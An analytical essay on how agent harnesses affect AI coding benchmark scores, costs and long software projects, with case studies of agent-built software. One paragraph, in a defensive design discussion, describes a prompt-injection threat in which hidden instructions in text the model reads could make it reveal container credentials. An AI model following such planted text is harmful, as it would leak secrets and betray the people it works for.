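Luck explains part of such gaps, and a larger part when a study includes more harnesses, because studies usually report the difference between the best and worst scores. If five equally good harnesses each ran once on 45 tasks, with the 13% disagreement that Liu and Han measured, their best and worst scores would still differ by about 9 points on average. On 445 tasks the difference would be about 3 points, and both figures are well below 27.4.

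A better explanation is how well each harness was connected to the benchmark. A benchmark needs an adapter, software that passes the task to the harness and collects its answer. If the adapter fails to collect a finished solution, for instance, the benchmark counts a failure even though the agent did the work. In Claw-SWE-bench, one harness running the same model scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That difference of 54.3 points is twice the range between harnesses. Zheng and colleagues' range may therefore partly reflect how much work went into each adapter.

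The other large figure comes from Harness-Bench, which tests office and software work in 300 simulated workspaces. In one task, an agent must collect application documents, using a newer résumé in place of an older one but keeping an earlier declaration that is still valid. Programs check the finished files and give partial credit. Liu and Han cite a range of 23.8 points between six harnesses, apparently from an earlier version with 106 tasks. For the current version, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of only 6.6 points between the overall averages of seven harnesses. Five of them are within one point of each other. Goose and especially Nanobot are at the low end, and Nanobot had the lowest score with six of the ten models.

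For nine of those models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points on the general tasks. Each pairing ran only once, so some of that gap is luck. The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. One cause was that it repeatedly tried to open files with a tool called "read", which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. Other models used the command line instead. In other tasks in Goose, Qwen kept reconsidering the details and never wrote down a plan.

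OpenCode was the best harness for Qwen3.8-27B in Yao and colleagues' study but the worst for the same model in Liu and Han's larger set. The tasks were different, and Yao and colleagues had also set the limit on reply length to the maximum that each model supports, which would have removed the fault that probably held OpenCode back in Liu and Han's study.

The choice of harness mattered more when a task had to be completely right. GLM-5.3 met every requirement in 35.8% of tasks with OpenCode and 22.3% with Codex, although its average scores with the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. A customer who can use a nearly finished report might not notice which harness was used.

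A model can also score much lower in a harness built for a rival's models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests office work across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. The benchmark ran both Opus and GLM-5.1 in four harnesses, and GLM-5.1's pass rate varied by less than one point among them. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in public submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, though different submitters may have used different settings.

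Training may be the reason. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while models without that training varied far less. But Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are built to work with any company's models, which may make them easier for a model to move to than Codex.

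### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the ARC Prize Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. The benchmark, which the foundation runs, is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by trying things out. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both scores when OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026.

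The Standard harness treats models from every company alike, and the foundation uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control what stays in the model's context as a game goes on. If a model spends fifty moves learning what a blue tile does and the harness drops that discovery, the model has to learn it again. The foundation's figures don't separate the effects of the individual features, so it is uncertain which of them mattered most.

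A gap of 37 points is too large to dismiss as luck, and it doesn't really conflict with Liu and Han's findings. Most SWE-bench tasks give the agent a written problem and a repository that it can reread at any time. In an unfamiliar game, much of the agent's information exists only in its history, so how the harness handles that history matters more. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) provides some support from programming. It tested a harness that shortens old tool results as the context fills up and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. Liu and Han report that this harness nearly doubled a small model's score when the context window held only 20,000 tokens.

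Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are real, but they are useful for different purposes. A firm that wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra can do a job should test it with the best harness available. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model should use the same harness for both, or at least let each company supply its own. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the Standard harness would credit Astra's weights with gains that came from its harness.

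A new harness can raise a model's success rate without giving it a new ability. To distinguish the two, *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds before and after an improvement to the harness. If single attempts succeed 20% of the time and are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. A new harness that raises the single-attempt rate to 60% has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If a hundred attempts in the old harness all fail and the new one succeeds, the model and harness together can do something they could not do before.

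A buyer may not care about that distinction, since reliable success is worth more than occasional success. The distinction matters more for safety evaluations, because a model that fails in a basic harness may succeed once somebody builds a better one.

### The cost of each success

Cost per success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. Liu and Han recorded the tokens in every run and priced them at each company's published rates. The table gives the average cost of one attempt at a hard task, in yuan for the Chinese models and dollars for Claude. Where there are two values, they come from two runs.

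| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥0.56, ¥0.52 | ¥0.97, ¥1.06 | ¥1.81, ¥2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.41, ¥1.63 | ¥4.13, ¥3.20 | ¥2.86, ¥2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.66 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | ¥0.41 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.31 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.39 | $0.39 | $0.42 | 1.08 |

Differences in cost repeated much more reliably than differences in success. With GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview, the harnesses ranked in the same order of cost both times. Which harness was cheapest depended on the model. OpenCode was the cheapest for three of these models, level with mini-SWE-agent for Claude Opus 5.5, and the most expensive for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

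The token formula from earlier explains why a harness with short instructions isn't always cheaper to run. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps, so Claude Code's extra text made it cost about twice as much. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. The model reread a growing history at each extra step, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

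GLM-5.3-Flash cost ¥4.28 per solved task in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode. It passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three attempts in OpenCode cost less than one in Claude Code, so a firm that can reliably check results could use the saving to retry failed tasks and solve more of them. If attempts were independent, at least one of three in OpenCode would succeed 78% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again.

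Vats and Golev report a far larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose over a similar number of turns. This ratio is hard to believe because Goose's total with Qwen 3.6 Plus works out at about 750 tokens per turn, too few to hold its instructions, its tool descriptions and a growing history. Vats and Golev mention that the harnesses count tokens differently, which may explain most of the gap. When Yao and colleagues measured the same two harnesses from the bills for every request, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, though Goose cost slightly more.

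Their own data show a clearer case of waste. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost $0.95 per general task and met every requirement 24.8% of the time, while OpenClaw cost $0.32 and did so 31.0% of the time. Each fully correct result therefore cost $3.82 in Nanobot and $1.03 in OpenClaw. Nanobot averaged 38 model requests per task, while the other harnesses averaged between 9 and 15. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in Pi. They also found that GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness.

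A harness can also come to use more tokens without anyone intending it. Over the 35 releases of Qwen Code, average use rose from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine to 668,000 in the latest ones. The fixed text grew by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%. After one update, which rewrote the search tools and the handling of tool output, token use rose 52% while the pass rate stayed at 26%. The developers' automatic tests all passed because they checked whether the code ran, not how many tokens an agent used.

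Most of the money goes on failed attempts. In the same study, a solved task took about 259,000 tokens and an unsolved one about 698,000. At a pass rate of 30.5%, there are 2.3 failures for each success, so failed attempts use about 86% of the tokens. A harness that stopped hopeless attempts halfway through could therefore save more than one with shorter instructions, even if it solved no extra tasks. But it would have to avoid stopping slow attempts that were going to succeed. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Nanobot, 51 of the 85 attempts that needed more than 40 requests still ended with a score of at least 80%.

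### Work too long for one session

Results on tasks that fit into one session can't show how much a harness adds to a project lasting days. On a longer project, the harness also has to divide the work, carry decisions from one session to the next and determine whether to continue. An ordinary agent loop ends when the model marks the job as finished, so the model may stop early even with money left in the budget. An outer harness can restart the model with a new task, which makes longer work possible even if no single session improves.

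Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, built an outer harness of this kind. It leaves an existing product such as Codex in place and runs it in a loop of planning, coding and testing. Each round adds a small piece that the system can verify, and the planner has to balance repairing old faults against adding new features. The coding agent tests its work as it goes, but the result is then evaluated separately. The system keeps the history of every version, and it specifies what each round must deliver but not how the agent should do it.

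They tested three pairings of harness and model: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Pi with MiniMax-M3. The comparison in each case was the same model in the same harness without the outer loop. They used three benchmarks:

- **ProgramBench** asks the agent to rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, as *Spine* (2026) explains.
- **FrontierSWE** has open-ended programming tasks, performance improvements and research problems.
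- **GameCraft-Bench** tests game development.

After three rounds, the outer loop had improved results by 52.25% on average and by 82.86% in the best case. These are relative gains, so the average gain would raise a score of 40 to about 61. All three pairings improved, so the gains are unlikely to have come from a quirk of one model.

The harder question is whether the agents without the loop had the same computing budget. Yan and colleagues' summary gives no budget for either side, and three rounds of planning, coding and testing would normally use far more tokens than one ordinary run. Extra attempts alone could produce an improvement of this size. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and we make three independent attempts and keep a success if there is one. The success rate becomes

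1 − (1 − *p*)³

For any *p* below about 62%, that is a relative gain of more than 52%. The comparison is generous because it assumes independent attempts and perfect selection of the best one, and these benchmarks may give partial credit. But it shows that the gain alone doesn't prove that the planning or the separate evaluation helped. *Doc2Harness* notes the same difficulty in studies where a model rewrites its own harness, since the improvement could come from letting the model search for longer.

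A fair test would give the ordinary harness as many tokens as the full loop used. If the loop still did better, the improvement would come from how it organises the work. Anthropic's game-maker test had the same weakness, since the full harness cost far more to run than the single agent. Cursor gave its old and new SQLite systems the same models and the same time limit, but with hundreds of agents working at once, one system could still have spent more than the other.

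An outer loop doesn't always help. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its manager and auditor raised Claude Code's success rate from 69.7% to 77.2% in one test. But on the chains of related bugs in the StateHarness experiments, the same system did slightly worse than Claude Code alone.

Equal budgets matter less if the only question is whether agents can now do longer work. A firm with $10,000 to spend on a program gains little from an agent that stops after $50, and a loop that can put the rest to use is valuable even if it is inefficient. Yan and colleagues ran their system on a first-person shooter for several days and more than 70 rounds. They describe the result as a playable game with a coherent story, working core mechanics, and polished graphics and sound. They report only this one demonstration and did not give a second agent the same time and budget without the loop, so it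 is unclear how far that agent would have got.

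## Do better models make the harness unnecessary?

Developers usually add a component to a harness because some model failed without it. Anthropic argues that each component reflects an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Once the model can do the job, the component only adds time and cost. If this is right, a firm that pays engineers to build a harness may gain an advantage that lasts only until the next model is released.

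Others expect that better models will make harder projects feasible, and that those projects will need new harness work. The developer of Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator harness agrees, predicting that some problems will disappear with the next model but that the range of useful harness designs will change without getting smaller.

The two views are compatible because the first is about a project that stays the same as models improve, and the second is about projects that grow with the models. A firm that only wants small bugs fixed may need less of a harness every year, but one that always attempts the largest program its agents can finish may always need one.

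### What Anthropic removed as its models improved

Anthropic changed its harness for long software projects over three models.

| Component | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Needed | Dropped | Not used |
| Division into features or sprints | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | Dropped |
| Planning | Initializer lists the features | Planner writes the specification | Planner kept |
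| Separate evaluator | None | Grades every sprint | Checks at the end of the build |

Sonnet 4.5 needed the resets because of its "context anxiety". Opus 4.5 did not have that problem, and Anthropic now calls the resets "dead weight".

The developer later cut the harness back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The developer then removed one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. It could build coherently without sprints, but it still needed the planner to set an ambitious scope.

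The evaluator's value came to depend on the task. Opus 4.5 was working near the limit of its ability, so the evaluator found serious faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably, so the evaluator was a waste of money on those, but it still helped with the hardest parts. Suppose that checking a feature costs $5 and that a fault costs $50 to repair if nobody notices it until later. A check that catches every fault then saves money only if the generator gets more than 10% of features wrong. If a better model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, the check is no longer worth its cost. It becomes worthwhile again if the firm gives the model harder features that it gets wrong 20% of the time.

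The developer tested the simplified harness with a one-sentence request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours and tested the program before handing it over. The evaluator praised the design but reported the immovable clips and missing instrument panels mentioned earlier, and also that effects had no graphical editors. After a round of repairs, the evaluator found that recording still didn't work and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging.

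The finished program was far from professional, but it had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls. The developer made a short piece of music just by instructing the program's built-in assistant, which set the tempo and key, wrote a melody and a drum track, and added reverb.

In this run, Opus 4.6 managed a large build without sprints, but it still left important features unfinished when it checked its own work. The developer didn't report a matching run with sprints, so we can't tell how much better or worse the program would have been with them. The $124 cost isn't evidence of a saving over the $200 game maker either, because the two programs were different.

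Anthropic tested these changes on builds lasting hours. Liu and Han found that no harness consistently performed best across seven models on SWE-bench Verified, so a more elaborate harness may add little on that benchmark.

### Which components a stronger model still needs

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simple harness and changed its planning, tools or context management while keeping the rest the same. Three of their four models were versions of Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, which allows a comparison of weaker and stronger models from one family. The fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5. The table shows how many percentage points each component added on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The figures for context management are averages over four methods.

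| Component | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| File and search tools, compared with a command line only | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Context management, 32,000-token window | +12.2 | +30.4 | +48.4 | +51.8 |
| Context management, 128,000-token window | +0.2 | +4.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 |

The results for planning fit the idea that better models make components unnecessary. The agent kept a written plan, which the harness added to every prompt. The smallest Nemotron ended 69% of its attempts without editing any file when it had no plan, and 28% when it had one. Planning made no statistically significant difference to the success rates of the three larger models. But a component can be worth keeping even if it no longer raises the success rate. Planning cut costs by about 30% for the largest Nemotron and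 for Mistral, mainly because they spent fewer steps rechecking their edits.

The special tools helped the smallest Nemotron but hindered the largest, which solved more tasks with only a command line and cost less than half as much. It could combine several operations in one command instead of calling a tool for each. Mistral doesn't fit this pattern. It solved slightly more tasks than the largest Nemotron when both had the tools, but it lost 23 points on SWE-bench without them. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line, Mistral did better without the tools. Its need for them seems to depend more on how it had learned to work than on its capability.

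Context management helped the larger Nemotron models more. Without it, an attempt failed as soon as the history outgrew the context window. The largest model took about 70 turns per attempt, compared with 40 for the smallest, so a small window cut off many attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A larger window removed most of the benefit, but only because the tasks then fit, and a project of several thousand steps would fill that window too.

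Even the best of these models were much less capable than frontier models, so we can't tell from the study exactly which components a current Claude or GPT model needs.

Some harness components handle problems that a better model can't prevent, such as server crashes. Anthropic's hosted agent service originally kept the harness, the session log and Claude's working files in one container (an isolated computing environment). If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic moved the log out of the container so that a new copy of the harness can read it and continue from the last recorded event.

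A more capable model may even need stricter security. In the original design, the container also held login credentials, so an attacker who hid instructions in text that Claude read might have persuaded it to reveal them. Anthropic could have limited what each credential allowed, but that would have assumed Claude wouldn't find a harmful use for limited access, and this assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. Anthropic instead put the credentials where code written by Claude can't reach them.

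Better models can also create new harness work. In the same service, Anthropic had given each agent a single container, partly because earlier models couldn't manage several environments at once. When newer models could, the single container became the limitation, and Anthropic had to build a way for one agent to send work to many environments.

### Training a model for its harness

Developers can also remove a harness component by training the model to do its job, as Guo and colleagues describe. But the model may learn the skill in a way that works only in the harness it was trained in.

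In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four fine-tuned open models, and the two base models they were built from, on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. The four had been trained further on examples of agents at work. For two of them, SWE-Lego and Nebius, those examples were runs in OpenHands.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B (base)* | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
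| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| *Qwen3-30B (base)* | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite is Nebius's drop from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because its tool requests were in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. Most of its attempts contained no action that OpenCode could carry out, so the score is almost no evidence of how well SWE-Lego programs.

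Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the dependence, because the base models' scores varied by fewer points. I think this is only partly right. A model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose, and base Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a larger proportional loss than Nebius's. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models in 15 of the 16 pairings, so a lot of what they learned carried over. The OpenHands scores are less comparable with the rest because they mostly come from earlier reports, while the researchers ran the other harnesses themselves.

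The researchers then tried to teach a model planning skills that would transfer to other harnesses. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each containing a plan followed by the work. Without a separate planning step, the model's score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Some of the skill may have transferred, but most of the benefit was limited to Claude Code, the harness that produced the examples.

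Other training experiments support the same conclusion. In *CoTrace* (2026), two trained versions of a model solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the original in the training setup, but at most about one more of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a basic harness. Both the benchmark and the harness changed, so either could explain the smaller gain. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) trained models in four harnesses at once. This raised scores by less than a point beyond what ordinary fine-tuning had achieved, while average scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by about 7 points.

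The kind of training also affects how well a model works in an unfamiliar harness. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two trained versions of a model in one. The version fine-tuned on recorded runs produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained in the study's sandbox.

A company that makes both a model and a harness can train the model to work with that harness, which may keep the harness useful. A customer who replaces it with a simpler one could then get worse results, even if the model is capable of the work.

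### Letting agents rewrite the harness

If every new model calls for a revised harness, much depends on how expensive the revision is. Researchers have begun to automate it.

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, write new harnesses for a fixed model. Each harness was a Python program that controlled the model's prompts, memory and retrieval of information. The system ran every candidate on a set of tasks and saved its code, scores and complete logs as files. Claude Code then searched these files for the causes of failures and wrote the next candidates. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

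On three text classification tasks, the best harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by hand, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. Most of the gain came from the task of predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy on a chemistry task fell from 16% to 14%.

The method worked much better with the complete logs. When Claude Code had only the code and scores of earlier candidates, the median new harness scored 34.6%. Adding summaries of the logs raised this to 34.9%, while the full logs raised it to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved enough to do the searching, so in this case better models made more harness engineering possible.

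In mathematics, the gains transferred to other models. A single harness raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. The evidence from programming is weaker. Meta-Harness produced the highest-scoring harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, but *TransHarness* (2026) points out that the search and the final evaluation used the same tasks. The paper also found that Meta-Harness made performance worse on DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark.

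In *HarnessBridge*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the main model unchanged and trained a second, very small model to manage what passes between the main model and the computer. The small model decides whether to keep, shorten or hide each part of the history, and it maintains a list of unresolved errors and goals. It can also reject an action if it can cite evidence in the history that the action would waste time. In one case, an agent had changed some code and kept checking it indirectly. The small model rejected the next such check and directed the agent to run the real test.

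The controller learned only from SWE-bench runs, but it also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Compared with Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness, it reduced GPT-5.4's input from 9.4 million tokens per task to 1.0 million without changing the success rate. With Claude Opus 4.7, input fell by 27% and the success rate rose from 64.0% to 65.2%, which is one extra task out of 89. Across five commercial models, the gain was zero to four tasks, so the main benefit was lower token use. The financial saving is probably smaller than the reduction in tokens, because these figures exclude the controller's own tokens and editing the history prevents the provider from reusing cached text.

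In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined what an agent learns when it improves its own harness. They used three models and eight programming languages. In each combination, the model studied its failures on 20 tasks and revised its instructions, stored lessons, tools and automatic reminders over three rounds. The researchers then tested the revised harness on 50 new tasks.

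The revised harnesses beat a minimal one in most combinations, and matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14 of 24. Many of the gains came from simple rules, such as compiling the code before submitting it. Another common rule was never to edit the test files. The benchmark adds its own versions later, and a conflict makes the whole solution fail. That rule raises scores, but it may be of little use to a customer who wants the agent to write tests.

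The models gained nothing in Python, where they already followed most of these rules. GPT-5-mini gained little in any language, although it was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent. It rarely made the procedural mistakes that a rule can prevent, and failed because it couldn't find the faulty code or write a correct repair. So a weak model doesn't always benefit more from a harness than a strong one does. Among the kinds of failure they could detect, Yang and colleagues found no case in which the new harness enabled a repair beyond the model's ability.

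When a harness developed for one programming language was used for another, it kept an average of 63% of the gain from a harness developed for the second language, and it helped in 18 of 20 pairings. The worst result came from using the JavaScript harness for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that adds checks on data types. The harness included an instruction to run the tests, but TypeScript code can pass its tests and still fail the type check, and the benchmark requires it to pass both. Yang and colleagues ran each search once, so the individual percentages are uncertain.

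Harnesses can also transfer between models. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) developed one with GPT-5.4 and reused it unchanged in five other setups, some of which were the same model with a different amount of reasoning. Scores rose by 2.3 to 10.1 points, though on the same benchmark used to develop the harness. *MemoHarness* (2026) moved harnesses to other benchmarks and found less consistent gains. One developed on Terminal-Bench raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 5.9 points, but results on legal tasks were mixed.

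*TransHarness* also explains why strong agents are harder to improve. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks, and a new harness rescues a share *r* of the failures but breaks a share *g* of the successes. The success rate changes by

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pg*

If the new harness fixes 20% of failures and breaks 4% of successes, an agent that succeeds half the time gains 8 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses 1.6 points, because it has few failures to fix and many successes to break. The change stops helping once the agent's success rate passes 83%. An old component can become harmful in the same way when a firm adopts a better model, even if the component itself hasn't changed. To notice this, the firm has to retest tasks the agent already does well, along with the failures it hopes to fix.

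## What has been built this way, and how much did people contribute?

Engineers have published detailed accounts of four large projects in which agents wrote the code: a product for OpenAI's own staff, Cursor's web browser, Anthropic's C compiler, and a new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Each author works for a company that sells the model or the harness, but outsiders have examined at least part of each of the last three projects.

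| | OpenAI's product | Cursor's browser | C compiler | New version of Bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 at the start | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, before release |
| Agents at once | Not published | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | About 64 |
| Duration | Five months | About a week for the longest run | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of the model | Not published | Not published | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
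| People in charge | Three engineers, later seven | Mainly one engineer | One researcher | One engineer |
| What already existed | A few templates | Web standards and free software libraries | Another compiler and several test suites | The old version and its tests |

### A product with no handwritten code

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write none of the code. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo doesn't name the product or link to its code, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

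The engineers chose what to work on, turned users' comments into conditions that a feature had to meet, and checked the results. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools. Whenever an agent failed, the engineers asked what it was missing and had an agent build that. For example, they let each agent start its own copy of the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs. They also set rules about which parts of the code could depend on which others, and enforced them with automatic checks.

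The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Each was about 670 lines long, so an engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day to review them all. The team made human review optional and left most of the reviewing to other agents.

Agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the repository, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working time, cleaning up the code. They then wrote their preferences as rules, such as using the shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and scheduled agents to find violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in less than a minute. Lopopolo doesn't report how much time the engineers now spend on cleanup in total.

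The team estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and engineers who had to type every line might have written a much smaller program.

### Cursor's browser and code migrations

Cursor's browser, FastRender, began as Wilson Lin's side project. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that once a run had started, people could only stop it, not steer it. He did his own work before and between runs, developing the browser and the system of planners and workers together in a research project of about three weeks. He was mainly studying the harness and never meant the browser for everyday use.

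The agents had copies of the web standards in the repository and could compare screenshots of their pages with reference images. They wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many faulty programs. Lin hadn't specified which parts they had to write themselves, so they used existing libraries for jobs such as arranging boxes on a page, including some that Lin thought they should have done themselves. Cursor's claim of a browser built "from scratch" is therefore only partly true.

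At first, it was unclear whether the browser worked. Two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build it, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly, and there were no build instructions. Three days later, after Cursor had added instructions, Willison built the browser and opened two websites. The pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign beside Google's search button. In Lin's demonstration later that month, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript didn't run because an agent had switched off the unfinished part that handles it.

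Lin explained that the harness allowed small errors by design, because agents would spend too long waiting for each other if every saved version had to compile. Errors usually disappeared within a few versions, and their number stayed stable. At the peak, the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions might cover only a few minutes. The failed builds therefore didn't prove that the browser had never worked.

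However, a program can be broken almost all the time even if each error is fixed quickly. Suppose agents save 2,000 versions an hour, 1% of them introduce an error, and each error lasts ten minutes. The code then contains 3.3 errors on average at any moment. If errors arrive at random, the code has none only about 4% of the time (e^(−3.3)). To get a version that people can use, someone has to hold back new work until the existing errors are fixed.

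Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees. The company expects changes to take about four times as long as in code that scores 4. It analyzed the structure of the code, not how well the browser displayed pages, and it sells the software that produced the scores.

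The company also repeats an estimate that the browser used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, worth several million dollars. That seems high for a single week. A screenshot in Willison's interview appears to show about 120 agents using 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours. At that rate, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. If the estimate is right, it must cover much more than one run.

Cursor said the browser had more than a million lines of code. Software Improvement Group counted more than three million and equated them with 110 years of one person's work. But lines of code don't measure how useful a program is. Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* that the critic who couldn't build Cursor's browser then made another in three days with a single Codex agent. It displays web pages with about 20,000 lines of Rust. At Software Improvement Group's rate, that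 is about nine months of work, and Cursor's browser represents 150 times as much. Cursor's browser probably does more, but a user would hardly find it 150 times as useful, and the extra code has to be maintained.

Cursor also tried long runs on its own product. In one, agents took more than three weeks to replace Solid, a library for building user interfaces, with another called React. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests, but in January 2026 Lin said it still needed careful review. In another run, an agent rewrote the code that renders video and made it 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that change. A merge is better evidence of value than a passing test because the company has to use and maintain the code afterwards. Lin doesn't say how long people spent reviewing the merged change.

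### A C compiler tested against another compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote one for the C language. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access and no planner. Each agent claimed a problem by creating a file named after it, worked on the problem, merged the result, and started again in a fresh session.

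Agents of equal status did badly in Cursor's early versions, where they avoided the hard problems. They did better on the compiler, probably because it had hundreds of separate failing tests and each agent could take a different one.

Carlini spent most of his effort on those tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts for compiling well-known programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks on every change. He also limited the tests' output to a few lines so it wouldn't fill the context window.

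Compiling the kernel was harder because it was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established free compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, the program switched some of them back to GCC to narrow down the fault. With one miscompiled file among 1,000, halving the number of possible files each time would find it in about ten tests. The agents could then work on different files at the same time. Carlini worked out how to divide the task himself, and his method depended on already having a working compiler.

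The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. It can build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor, as well as SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most test suites. It also has serious limitations:

- On ordinary PC processors, it relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux. Its own version of that code takes up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, still have bugs. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's instead.
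- It can't compile every project, and the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

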